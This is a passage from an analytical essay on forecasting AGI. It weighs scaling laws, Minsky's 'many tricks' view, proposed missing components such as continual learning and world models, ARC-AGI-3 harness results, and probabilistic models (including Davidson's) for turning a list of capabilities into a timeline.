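Later researchers have treated the formula with more caution. *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) notes that researchers dispute the exact constants but still build on the laws. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened. The approach also extends beyond next-token prediction to networks that generate text by gradual refinement. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025),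 these networks had similar exponents but needed more data for their size.

Developers no longer closely follow the Chinchilla recipe either, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for a fixed training budget. A company that will run a model for millions of users often trains a smaller one on far more text, because smaller models cost less to run.

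The main weakness of scaling laws for forecasting is that they predict loss, not capabilities. A forecaster can't tell from a predicted loss of 1.94 whether a model can do long division, let alone when a later model will manage a research project.

Since 2022 developers have also scaled reinforcement learning and the amount of computation a model does when answering. In reinforcement learning, they reward a language model for correct solutions, usually to problems that a program can check. A model can do more computation when answering by, for example, writing out a long chain of reasoning or making several attempts. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it reported that accuracy in competition mathematics rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation when answering.

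The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a clear demonstration in January 2025 with R1-Zero, a network first trained to predict text and then rewarded for correct answers and for keeping to a set format. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. During training it also began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps, although no one had programmed it to do so. Going back over steps is roughly the job Minsky gave to the "critics" in his model of the mind. The original network had probably been trained on plenty of text in which people check their work, so the rewards may have strengthened this behaviour rather than created it.

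Reinforcement learning also restores some of the decomposition view. Developers need problems and a way to grade the answers, and these are easier to produce for mathematics and programming than for, say, management. If each kind of work needs its own problems, people will still be building capabilities one at a time, but by writing tests instead of mechanisms. How much of this work remains depends on how far training on one kind of problem improves performance on others.

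### Improvements that help everything at once

A sceptic might say that today's systems are already piles of tricks. Every large language model depends on years of work on splitting text into tokens, filtering data, adjusting the size of each training step and keeping thousands of chips busy. Even the comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher is not perfectly controlled, because Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the procedure that updates a network's parameters.

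Defenders of general learning accept the long list of technical improvements but deny that they are tricks in Minsky's sense, because an improvement such as a better optimiser tends to help with whatever the network is learning. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the language model Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects on MMLU, tied in two and did worse in four. If the changes made between the two models had been a bag of tricks, they would have helped in only a few subjects.

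Reinforcement learning provides similar evidence. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of actor-critic methods, in which one part of a system chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. In the study, general techniques for stabilising a network's training improved results across a variety of environments by much more than techniques specific to reinforcement learning.

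This reply applies to most improvements to training, but not to every part of a commercial product. A component that turns images into a form the network can use mainly helps with images, and a collection of programming exercises helps most with programming. Engineers also still have to find the general improvements, so a forecast may depend less on the number of capabilities but just as much on the pace of research.

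### Minsky's 1990 claims about networks

The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, is a good test of some specific predictions Minsky made about neural networks in his 1990 essay. He wrote that the uniformity of these networks made them "virtually unable to do more than one thing at a time", at least above the level of simple association. He blamed this on the lack of an architecture for adequate short-term memory. He also claimed that making a trained network do something else would generally require completely changing its connection strengths.

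The last claim was reasonable for a network that had learned to sort images into ten categories, but it is false of large language models. A user can ask the same model for a translation and then for a computer program by changing the input text, while the connection strengths stay the same.

A transformer can do this because of attention. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and in every layer it computes three further lists from each: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what a token is looking for, the key what it offers to others, and the value the information it passes on. The network compares each query with the available keys and mixes the corresponding values in proportion to how well they match:

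$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, $d$ is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. In "Mary gave Jack the book because he asked for it", the query for "he" could match the key for "Jack" and bring in information about him.

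The context window is the stretch of text a model can attend to at once, and it serves as short-term memory. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used windows of 1,024 tokens, or a couple of pages. By 2024 Google offered a model with a window of a million tokens. A model can also write down an intermediate result and read it back later. To work out $(3+4)\times(5+6)$, it can write 7, then 11, then multiply them. This answers Minsky's objection that a uniform network cannot handle a problem nested inside another because the inner calculation would overwrite the outer one.

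Minsky had said that enough short-term memory might easily fix this fault, and he suggested a stack of temporary K-lines. He was right that short-term memory was missing, but the remedy turned out to be one uniform operation repeated in every layer, and models learned through training what to store and retrieve. Part of his complaint still holds. Standard attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons, and models often overlook details in the middle of a long document. The context window also empties when a conversation ends, unless other software saves its contents.

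Minsky's claim about doing several things at once has held up better. He and Papert had argued that two unrelated tasks will interfere with each other if a network's parts interact closely, and that if the network divides itself between the tasks, each gets a smaller share of it. Attention eases this problem. Each layer contains several attention heads, which are separate sets of queries, keys and values working in parallel, so one head can connect a pronoun to a name while another follows the grammar. The heads share the same design but become different through training.

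These are parts of one task, however, and Minsky meant separate tasks. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), Xiong and colleagues gave language models prompts that mixed examples of several tasks. The models assigned substantial probability to the right answer for each task in a single pass. But a model has to output one token at a time, and after choosing one it tended to continue with only one of the tasks.

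In practice, developers avoid the problem by running many copies of a model, each with its own context window. Minsky anticipated this when he wrote that the only answer was more hardware. His limit therefore applies to a single stream of text and does little to restrict what a whole system can do.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), François Chollet, a French AI researcher then at Google, agrees with Turing that intelligence is an ability to learn, but doubts that a long list of learned skills is evidence of it. He describes two traditions in thinking about the mind. One treats intelligence as a collection of skills for particular tasks, and he names Minsky as its most prominent supporter in AI. The other treats it as a general capacity to learn, with the mind beginning as a blank slate. He sees a neural network with random initial connection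 strengths as a modern version of that slate.

Chollet rejects both the view that the mind is a set of built-in programs and the view that it starts out blank. People master skills that evolution could not have prepared them for, such as driving, so the mind must be more than built-in programs. Drawing on developmental psychology, he also argues that infants start with some basic knowledge of objects, goals, numbers and space, which makes later learning possible. His description of Minsky's theory as a collection of fairly static programs fits the agents better than the managers, K-lines and stages of growth that Minsky added to them.

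His case against counting skills is that a developer can buy them. One way is to write the solution into the program, as chess engineers did. Another is to supply so much training data that the system meets nearly every situation in advance. Either can produce an excellent score while leaving the system no better at the next unfamiliar task. Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system turns what it has into new skills. Leaving out several weights, his formula averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

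$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is what it sees while learning. If two systems become equally skilled at a surprising task, one that learned it from three examples scores much higher than one that needed three million.

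By this standard, language models look much less impressive than their exam results suggest. On a common estimate, a child has heard or read about 100 million words by the age of thirteen. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly ten thousand times as many. Defenders of scaling reply that pre-training should be compared with evolution plus childhood, and that a trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its context window. Chollet's formula partly accounts for this, because it counts whatever the system brings to the task as priors. To limit the advantage from such priors, he also designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles that each require the solver to infer a new rule from a few examples.

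The commentary *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence. The distinction affects what forecasters should measure. If AGI means matching people across most existing cognitive work, developers might achieve it by training systems on one skill after another, however inefficiently, as long as data and computation stay affordable. But if much of that work involves problems nobody has encountered before, no collection of separately trained skills will be enough, and learning efficiency is the better measure.

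## The case for a general learner with missing parts

Some researchers take a position between Minsky's and Sutton's, accepting a general learner but expecting builders to add a few missing parts. They disagree about which parts are missing and whether to list them as brain regions, software modules or research problems.

### Karpathy's brain regions

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led computer vision for Tesla's self-driving cars, gave his list in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel asked him which part of human intelligence AI had most failed to replicate, and Karpathy went through the brain region by region.

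He compared the transformer to a piece of cortex, because both seem able to learn patterns in whatever input they get. He also compared written-out reasoning to the work of the prefrontal cortex, and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning to some of what the basal ganglia do. He tentatively counted all three brain parts as replicated. He could not name a counterpart to the hippocampus, which people need to form new long-term memories, or to the amygdala, which he associated with emotions and instincts. He thought engineers might be able to skip the cerebellum.

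Karpathy called these analogies imperfect, and his ticks are generous. For example, Cannell described the basal ganglia as controlling which brain regions pass information to which others, but Karpathy's tick for them covers only reinforcement learning. A region can therefore be ticked off while one of its possible functions is still missing.

His own career offers a more concrete example of a missing part. At OpenAI he worked on an agent that learned to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, and was rewarded too rarely to learn much. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model, which already has useful representations of what is on the page. Reinforcement learning needed those representations first. The items on a list may therefore depend on each other, and someone who works on them in the wrong order can make almost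 no progress.

### Continual learning

Karpathy described continual learning in more detail than any other missing part. It means continuing to learn after training ends without losing earlier learning. A released language model normally can't do this, because its connection strengths stay fixed and its context window empties after each conversation.

Patel illustrated the difference between these two kinds of memory with Meta's language model Llama 3. Its 70-billion-parameter version trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives it roughly 0.07 bits of storage per training token. When it reads a token in its context window, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data, some 35 million times as much. This compares storage space, not how much the model understands, but it fits Karpathy's description of trained knowledge as a "hazy recollection" and the context window as working memory.

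Karpathy thinks people move information from one to the other during sleep. A machine version might review the day's events, generate practice material from them and train on it. It might change only a small set of extra connection strengths for each user, leaving the main network unchanged.

Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had tried something similar earlier in 2025, in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. Their model read a passage, wrote its own study notes and trained on them. Reinforcement learning rewarded notes that helped the model answer questions later without the passage. Accuracy rose to 47.0 per cent, from 33.5 per cent when the model trained on the passage alone. But as the model studied more passages, it got worse at questions about earlier ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is the main reason that continual learning requires more than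 continuing to train the model.

### LeCun's six modules

LeCun's list is a design for a complete agent. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model fills in what perception misses and predicts what each possible action would lead to.
- The cost module scores how bad a state is. The builder fixes part of it, which plays the role of pain or hunger, and another part learns to predict future costs.
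- Short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states.
- The actor proposes actions.
- The configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand.

Most of these would learn by the same general procedure that trains today's networks. To plan, the agent starts from a state $s_t$ and considers an action $a_t$. The world model $F$ predicts the next state, and the cost module $C$ scores it:

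$$s_{t+1}=F(s_t,a_t), \qquad \min_{a_1,\ldots,a_T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_{t+1})$$

The agent adjusts its imagined actions until it can't lower the total predicted cost any further. It then carries out the first action, looks at the result and plans again.

LeCun wants the world model to learn largely from video. Predicting video is harder than predicting text, because a language model can give a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next frame. His solution is to have the model predict an abstract description of what comes next. A network watching a car approach a red light would have to predict that the car stops, but not how each leaf in the background moves.

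LeCun prefers a single principle to a collection of mechanisms, but his design still needs a manager. This part, the configurator, is the least developed. LeCun left open how it would learn to break a complicated task into smaller goals, which is much of what Minsky wanted managers to do.

LeCun still had a low opinion of large language models in January 2026. Reasoning models weaken one part of his case, since they try out and discard solutions before they answer. But they do this mostly in text, whereas LeCun wants a system that can predict the physical consequences of its actions.

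### Byrnes's two systems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he describes the neocortex as a fairly uniform machine that builds a predictive model and uses it to choose actions that bring reward. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which are older, contain evolved instincts. In later work he calls them the steering system because they determine what the learning system is rewarded for.

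Byrnes also replies to Minsky's four hundred years. Biologists have studied a cluster of about thirty neurons in the lobster's stomach for decades and still can't fully explain how it works. Yet its function is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code. Byrnes argues that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what that is and write a program that does the same, ignoring the rest of the circuit's complexity.

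He is much more confident of this for the neocortex than for the instincts. An instinct might help in 500 common situations and do harm in 499 others, and evolution would keep it even though it has no tidy explanation. According to a reply below the essay, AGI does not require understanding human social instincts, though understanding them would help with building AGI that shares human values. If that is right, the absence of most of the steering system from today's AI would not delay AGI.

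Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) assumes for the sake of argument that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep neural networks, which nobody has yet worked out. Byrnes says he does not exactly believe this. If it were true, the only missing part would be the learner itself, and adding memory or planning to a language model would not supply it.

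### Six unsolved problems

Another list, popular with people who doubt that AGI is near, consists of six research problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability.

Hierarchical planning means dividing a task into smaller tasks and dividing those again. Making a sandwich involves getting bread, which involves walking to the kitchen. Data efficiency means learning from few examples. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 human games. At ten minutes each, that is more than 18 years of continuous play. Generalisation means coping with situations unlike those in training, and reliability means getting things right nearly every time. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time makes a thousand times as many mistakes as one that is right 99.999 per cent of the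 time.

The last three differ from the items on Karpathy's or LeCun's lists because they don't obviously correspond to components. An engineer can build a memory, but reliability might improve through a new part, better data or a larger network. Anyone who counts all six as missing parts is therefore assuming that ordinary training will not fix them.

### One model on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is an unusually clear test of whether developers can add a missing part. It is a benchmark of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Players get no instructions and have to discover both the rules and the goal, but people can solve every game.

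The score for each level depends on how many actions a player takes. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it is the human number of actions divided by the model's number, squared, and capped at 100 per cent. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needed 10 therefore scores 1 per cent.

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

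The Standard harness lets a model choose which written notes to carry forward. Astra developed a compact code for its notes. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", records a planned series of changes to coloured mechanisms. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this helps. In July, OpenAI examined how its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol played on the then-official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

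Suppose a model infers on move 12 that a lever turns a bridge, and plans to pull the lever after fetching a key. If it keeps only the note "pulled lever, bridge turned", it may have no record on move 13 of why the key mattered. If it also keeps its reasoning, it can continue with the plan.

Astra's two headline scores come from runs with different amounts of reasoning, so the gap is clearer at a single setting. At "high" reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the adapter, and the adapter run cost less than half as much. At "none", it scored 35.2 and 96.7 per cent. The model should have little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of that gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

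Whether this made the test too easy depends on what the harness adds. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game with a harness hand-crafted for it, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. Much of the higher score was therefore due to the people who built the harness. Astra's adapter contained no knowledge of the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. The human testers also kept their train of thought from one move to the next.

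So the adapter supplied a missing part, but a fairly modest one. It gave Astra a better memory of the game it was playing without changing Astra's connection strengths, which is closer to repairing working memory than to adding the hippocampus Karpathy was looking for.

The part also needs a model that can use it. The same two settings raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the benchmark's public games. Those games are somewhat harder than the ones in Astra's test, but that is unlikely to explain most of the sixty-point gap between the two models. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so even this added part relies partly on training.

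A more elaborate harness may compensate for a weaker model. Strands Agents, which makes harnesses, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95 per cent with its harness and 30.16 per cent without it. These are the vendor's own figures, and a full harness can do much more than preserve memory.

### Can training fill the gaps?

Critics object that models often gain a capability on these lists through further training, without anyone building a new component. A well-known example comes from a January 2022 podcast, in which LeCun said that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, and that no text explains something so obvious. He concluded that a model trained only on text would never learn it, however large it became. Within about a year, language models were answering questions about this example correctly.

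ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen in a similar way. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7 in spring 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 and 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July. Astra then reached 62.7 per cent without the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats that score as directly comparable with GPT-5.6's, and still calls the increase enormous. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a later score of 81.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Standard harness.

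ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. This is direct evidence against the claim that language models have made no progress on generalisation or data efficiency, although it concerns learning within a game, not the vast amount of data used in training.

The table shows the status of the disputed items. It leaves out LeCun's perception, short-term memory and actor modules, which already have rough counterparts in AI systems.

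| Part | Who lists it | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning and lasting memory | Karpathy; the six-problem list | Harnesses preserve memory within a task (September 2026). Updating the network itself still causes forgetting in experiments (2025). |
| World model and learning from video | LeCun; the six-problem list | Astra builds working models of simple games, according to ARC Prize (September 2026). The physical world is much harder. |
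| Hierarchical planning, including LeCun's configurator | LeCun; the six-problem list | Astra plans several steps ahead in unfamiliar games (September 2026). Open-ended tasks are a harder test. |
| Instincts and drives | Karpathy; LeCun; Byrnes | Developers choose the rewards. Human social instincts may not be necessary for AGI. |
| A brain-like learning algorithm | Byrnes, as an assumption | Unknown when he wrote (2021). |
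| Data efficiency | The six-problem list | Astra needs fewer actions than most people in new games (September 2026), but language models still train on far more text than anyone could read. |
| Generalisation | The six-problem list | 81.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, according to Faisal (December 2026). |
| Reliability | The six-problem list | The Next Web reports that hallucination on one knowledge test fell from 92 to 51 per cent with Astra (September 2026). |

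Defenders of the lists can answer that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a company has solved the general problem, since developers may have trained their models on many similar games. The Decoder notes that Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's improvement, and that targeted data and reinforcement learning are plausible causes. It adds that independent tests suggest narrower gains. ARC Prize also stresses that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Because the companies publish little about their methods, outsiders can't rule out a new component in these models.

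This is a reasonable answer, but if every success counts as narrow practice, no result could remove an item from the list. A useful list would come with tests chosen in advance. For continual learning, a developer could teach a model a company's procedures in January, then check in March whether it still follows them without being given them again and whether it has kept its older skills.

Patel suggested to Karpathy that continual learning might also emerge from training. The ability to learn from examples in the context window emerged when networks learned to predict text, without anyone building it in. If developers rewarded models for remembering things across many sessions, models might learn to update themselves or write to an external memory. Karpathy was not convinced, because today's models start every session from the same state.

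They may both be partly right. Training could teach a model what to remember and when to look it up, but a developer still has to give it somewhere to keep the information between sessions, either an external store or a way to change the network's connection strengths. Astra's results show a similar division on a smaller scale, because the harness kept the record and training had taught the model how to use it.

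## How the number of tricks turns into a date

Neither Karpathy's handful of brain regions nor Minsky's hundred mechanisms implies a date. To get one, a forecaster has to assume how long each item takes and how work on one item affects the others. With a hundred items of about four years each, the second assumption can change the total time from four years to more than a thousand.

The calculations below are illustrations unless they come from a named source. The four-year figure comes from Minsky's remark, and nobody has measured how long it takes to replicate a mechanism of the mind.

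### One item after another

In the simplest forecast, one team works through the list in order. If each of 100 mechanisms takes four years, the total is $100 \times 4 = 400$ years, which is the figure Minsky gave Bernstein.

He may have got his figure this way, but that is an inference. His four years seem to be the time needed to understand all the mechanisms, not each one, so he could have meant that fitting them together takes a hundred times as long. Or he may just have wanted a large round number.

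Forecasting is easy if one team works through the list in sequence, because half the list takes half the time. At four years per item, the team would have solved 50 of the 100 items after 200 years and would have 200 years to go. Research fields usually work on several items at once, though. Ten teams with ten items each would finish in 40 years, and a hundred teams with one item each would finish in four.

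### All items at once

Those figures assume that every item takes exactly four years. In practice, some research problems take longer than others, and this variation alone changes the answer. A standard way to model it is with an exponential waiting time, where the chance of a solution in the coming year stays the same however long people have already worked on the problem. If the average wait is four years, that chance is about 22 per cent.

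If two teams each work on one such problem, the first solution takes two years on average, because either team could produce it. The other problem then takes another four years on average, because in this model past effort brings it no closer. Solving both therefore takes six years on average, compared with four for either one alone.

With 100 problems, the first solution arrives after 4/100 of a year on average, or about two weeks. The next wait is 4/99 of a year, and the waits keep growing until one problem remains and the wait is four years. Bibinger (2013), in *Notes on the sum and maximum of independent exponentially distributed random variables*, sets out the general result, which the mathematician Alfréd Rényi published in 1953. When every problem has the same average wait, the expected finish is a simple sum:

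$$4\left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{99}+\cdots+\frac{1}{2}+1\right)\approx 20.7 \text{ years}$$

On average, researchers solve half of the hundred problems in 2.8 years and 90 of them in 9.0 years. The last ten take another 11.7 years, even though they are no harder than the rest. Researchers just had bad luck with them, and among a hundred problems there will nearly always be a few that take very long by chance.

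This is why the time taken to solve half the problems is a poor guide to the time needed to solve them all. A forecaster who saw 50 problems solved after 2.8 years and assumed a constant pace would expect the rest to be solved by year 5.5, about fifteen years too early. After ten years researchers would have solved about 92 problems, but the chance that they had solved all 100 would be about 1 in 5,000. By year 20 that chance would be about 50 per cent.

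The expected date of AGI therefore depends heavily on how AGI is defined. It is about 21 years away if AGI requires all 100 capabilities, but nine years away if 90 are enough.

The exponential model probably overestimates the time needed for problems on which people make steady, visible progress. The waits for those problems would vary less, and the finish would move closer to four years. But the model also gives every item the same average difficulty, which leads it to underestimate the time.

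### One hard item

Suppose that 99 of the problems still have an average wait of four years, but one has an average wait of 40. The 99 ordinary problems take about 20.7 years. There is about a 60 per cent chance that the hard one is still unsolved by then, in which case it needs another 40 years on average:

$$20.7 + 0.60 \times 40 \approx 45 \text{ years}$$

A single change to a list of 100 problems has more than doubled the time needed to solve them all. Researchers could hardly tell this from their early progress, because they would still solve half the problems in about 2.8 years.

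Faster progress on the ordinary problems also does little to shorten the total time. If researchers worked twice as fast on all 99 of them, the expected time to finish would fall only from 45 years to 41, compared with 28 if they worked twice as fast on the hard one instead.

A forecaster should therefore spend less time counting tricks and more time looking for the hardest one. It is difficult to recognise in advance. People find calculus harder than understanding speech, but calculus was easier to automate.

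### When the items affect each other

Minsky's theory requires the parts to work together, whereas the calculation so far treats them as separate problems. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 parts. If one team took a month to get each pair working properly, it would need about 412 years, on top of the time to build the parts. This is also close to Minsky's four hundred years, so the match with $100 \times 4$ is weak evidence of what he had in mind.

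Good organisation would reduce the work. Suppose engineers arrange the parts in ten groups of ten, so that each part interacts directly only with others in its group, and each group interacts with the other groups as a single unit. There are then 45 pairs of parts inside each group and 45 pairs of groups, for a total of $10 \times 45 + 45 = 495$ pairs. At a month each, they would take about 41 years. Minsky's managers could provide this kind of organisation, which is one reason to take them as seriously as the tricks. Training may avoid much of the pair-by-pair work, because it adjusts all of a network's connections together.

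The forecast is also shorter if many capabilities depend on the same advances. If 100 capabilities depend on only five advances, each with an average wait of four years, researchers working on all five at once would finish in about nine years. The number of solved capabilities would rise by perhaps twenty at a time. If all 100 depended on one advance, the average wait would be four years, and the count could go from 0 to 100 in one step.

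But a shared cause speeds up only the capabilities that share it. Suppose one advance delivers all 99 ordinary capabilities, while the hard one still needs separate work with an average wait of 40 years. That advance would look like the arrival of AGI, but it would shorten the expected time to complete the list only from 45 years to about 40.

Defenders of a general learning method would deny that the hard item needs separate work, since a larger learner may be enough. Suppose that the effective scale of training doubles every year and that the most demanding capability needs about a thousand times today's scale. It would arrive in ten years, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and adding fifty easier capabilities to the list would not delay it. The count of solved items could still be misleading. If most capabilities needed nearly a thousandfold increase, the count would stay low for nine years and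 then rise sharply.

Solved items can also speed up work on the rest. For instance, a program that writes good code could help engineers build other programs. If each solved item in the one-at-a-time forecast makes the next one take 5 per cent less time, the total falls from 400 years to about 80. The first 50 items take 74 of those years and the last 50 take less than six, whereas with a hundred parallel problems the second half took far longer than the first.

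Minsky described an opposing effect in his 1990 essay. He wrote that important advances become harder to make early in a field's life as researchers solve the easier problems, and that newcomers have more to learn. If each solved item makes the next take 2 per cent longer, the total rises from 400 years to about 1,250. If each makes the next take 2 per cent less time, the total falls to about 173. A small difference in the strength or direction of feedback therefore changes the total more than quite a large error in the length of the list.

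### Why an average score misleads

Forecasters often replace the list with a single average score, such as "90 per cent of human performance". This hides how the parts combine. Suppose a job has ten steps and a system gets each of them right 90 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, it completes the whole job only 35 per cent of the time:

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

To complete the job 90 per cent of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99 per cent of the time, which means making roughly a tenth as many errors per step as it does now.

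Another system might do nine of the steps perfectly and be unable to do the tenth. Its average is also 90 per cent, but it never completes the job. If the first system's errors all fell in the same tenth of its attempts, it would complete 90 per cent of its jobs. A system with a 90 per cent average could therefore complete anywhere from none of its jobs to 90 per cent of them.

If the first system could notice each failed step and retry it once, with the same chance of success, its reliability per step would rise from 90 to 99 per cent, and it would complete about 90 per cent of its jobs. Minsky assigned this error checking to critics, and a list of the ten steps would not include it.

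### How long is the list?

Minsky never settled on how many tricks the brain has. In *I want an anti-fad fad*, a January 2011 recording for Web of Stories, he said people have "maybe 20 or 30" strategies for learning, thinking and solving problems, plus some higher-level management. In his 1998 interview with Edge, he said the brain has several hundred "sub-organs" and that researchers probably needed several hundred new ideas to understand it. His 1990 essay described thousands of specialised subsystems.

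The table converts four of these counts into dates, using 300 for "several hundred," 2,000 for "thousands," and an average of four years per item.

| Minsky's count | Items used | One after another | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or 30 strategies (2011) | 30 | 120 years | 16 years |
| About 100 mechanisms (1982) | 100 | 400 years | 21 years |
| Several hundred sub-organs (1998) | 300 | 1,200 years | 25 years |
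| Thousands of subsystems (1990) | 2,000 | 8,000 years | 33 years |

If people work on one trick at a time, the number of tricks determines the date. If they work on all of them at once, doubling a long list adds less than three years. Going from 30 tricks to 2,000 adds about 17 years, less than the 24 years added by a single hard trick.

The comparison is a little unfair to the longer lists, because a strategy for solving problems may involve dozens of brain subsystems and should take longer to replicate than any one of them. The time per item therefore has to suit the size of the items being counted. An analyst who splits one four-year item into two and gives each four years doubles the estimated work without any new evidence. Of Minsky's figures, the several hundred new ideas come closest to what a forecaster needs, because they refer to work still to be done. But they are ideas for understanding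 the brain, and engineers may be able to match what it does with fewer.

A short list of missing parts does not guarantee an early date either. Six parts with an average wait of four years each, all under way at once, would take about ten years. If one of them instead has an average wait of 40 years, the total rises to about 41 years, close to the 45 years for a list of 100 parts with one hard part.

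### Davidson's conjunction of tasks

Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), worked out how a list affects the probability of AGI when nobody knows how hard the items are. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

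Davidson's basic model has no list. It treats each year since 1956, when the field of AI began, as an attempt at AGI with a constant but unknown chance of success. He starts with a chance of 1 in 300 for the first year and lowers it after each failure. After $n$ failed years, the chance for the next year is:

$$\frac{1}{300+n}$$

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1 in 364. The chance of success at some point in the 16 years to the end of 2036 was about 4.2 per cent.

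Davidson then considers AGI as a conjunction, a goal that requires several things to be true together. He compares it to predicting that by 2036 people will have a unified theory of physics, land a person on Mars and construct a building more than a kilometre tall. One would naturally estimate the probability of each separately and multiply the results. AGI might similarly require automating driving, teaching, consulting and other work. Or it might require a set of abilities such as good memory, exploration and hierarchical planning, which looks much like a list of missing parts.

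In the conjunctive model, each task has its own unknown difficulty, and success at one gives no information about another. Davidson had already allowed for AGI's many requirements when he chose 1 in 300, which gives about a 25 per cent chance of success in the first 100 years. He therefore keeps that total fixed as he adds tasks, and gives each task a higher chance so that multiplying the probabilities doesn't make AGI less likely. With two tasks, each has a 1 in 100 chance of success in the first year and about a 50 per cent chance within a century, so the chance of succeeding at both within a century is about 25 per cent.

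The two-task version gives a 15.4 per cent chance that both would have fallen by the end of 2020 and a 20.0 per cent chance by the end of 2036. Since AGI had not arrived by 2020, the chance that it arrives in the following 16 years is:

$$\frac{0.200-0.154}{1-0.154}\approx 5.4\%$$

With 100 tasks, the probability is 6.9 per cent. It rises because success in the first few years would have required solving every task quickly, so more of the fixed total for the century falls in later years. Davidson finds this more realistic than the basic model, in which 1957 is the most likely year. He gets a similar but stronger effect when he assumes that researchers have to complete the tasks in order.

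These results depend on not knowing how many tasks remain. Davidson assumes only that at least one was unsolved in 2020. In an appendix, he calculates the odds for a forecaster who knows the number, supposing that researchers have tried and failed at each remaining task since 1956 and that each task had a 50 per cent chance of being solved in its first year. With one task left, AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. The chance falls to 4 per cent with two left, 0.8 per cent with three and 0.03 per cent with five. Over a century, it falls less steeply, from 61 per cent with one task left to 8 per cent with five.

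These figures don't depend on how many tasks researchers have already solved. If they had solved 997 out of 1,000, the last three would look just as hard as if there had only ever been three. Davidson points this out to show how strong the assumption of independence is. Most people would take 997 successes as a sign that the methods work and that the last three tasks might soon be solved too. Supporters of general learning make the same inference, but the assumption of independence rules it out.

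The starting date matters almost as much. Davidson suggests, but does not model, a case in which researchers have been trying the remaining tasks for only about five years. His formula then gives each task about a 73 per cent chance of being solved within the next 16 years, and all three about a 38 per cent chance, compared with 0.8 per cent in the earlier calculation. Someone who thinks that AI lacks three parts therefore has to decide, for example, whether researchers have been working on lasting memory since 1956 or only since they had a general learner to attach it to.

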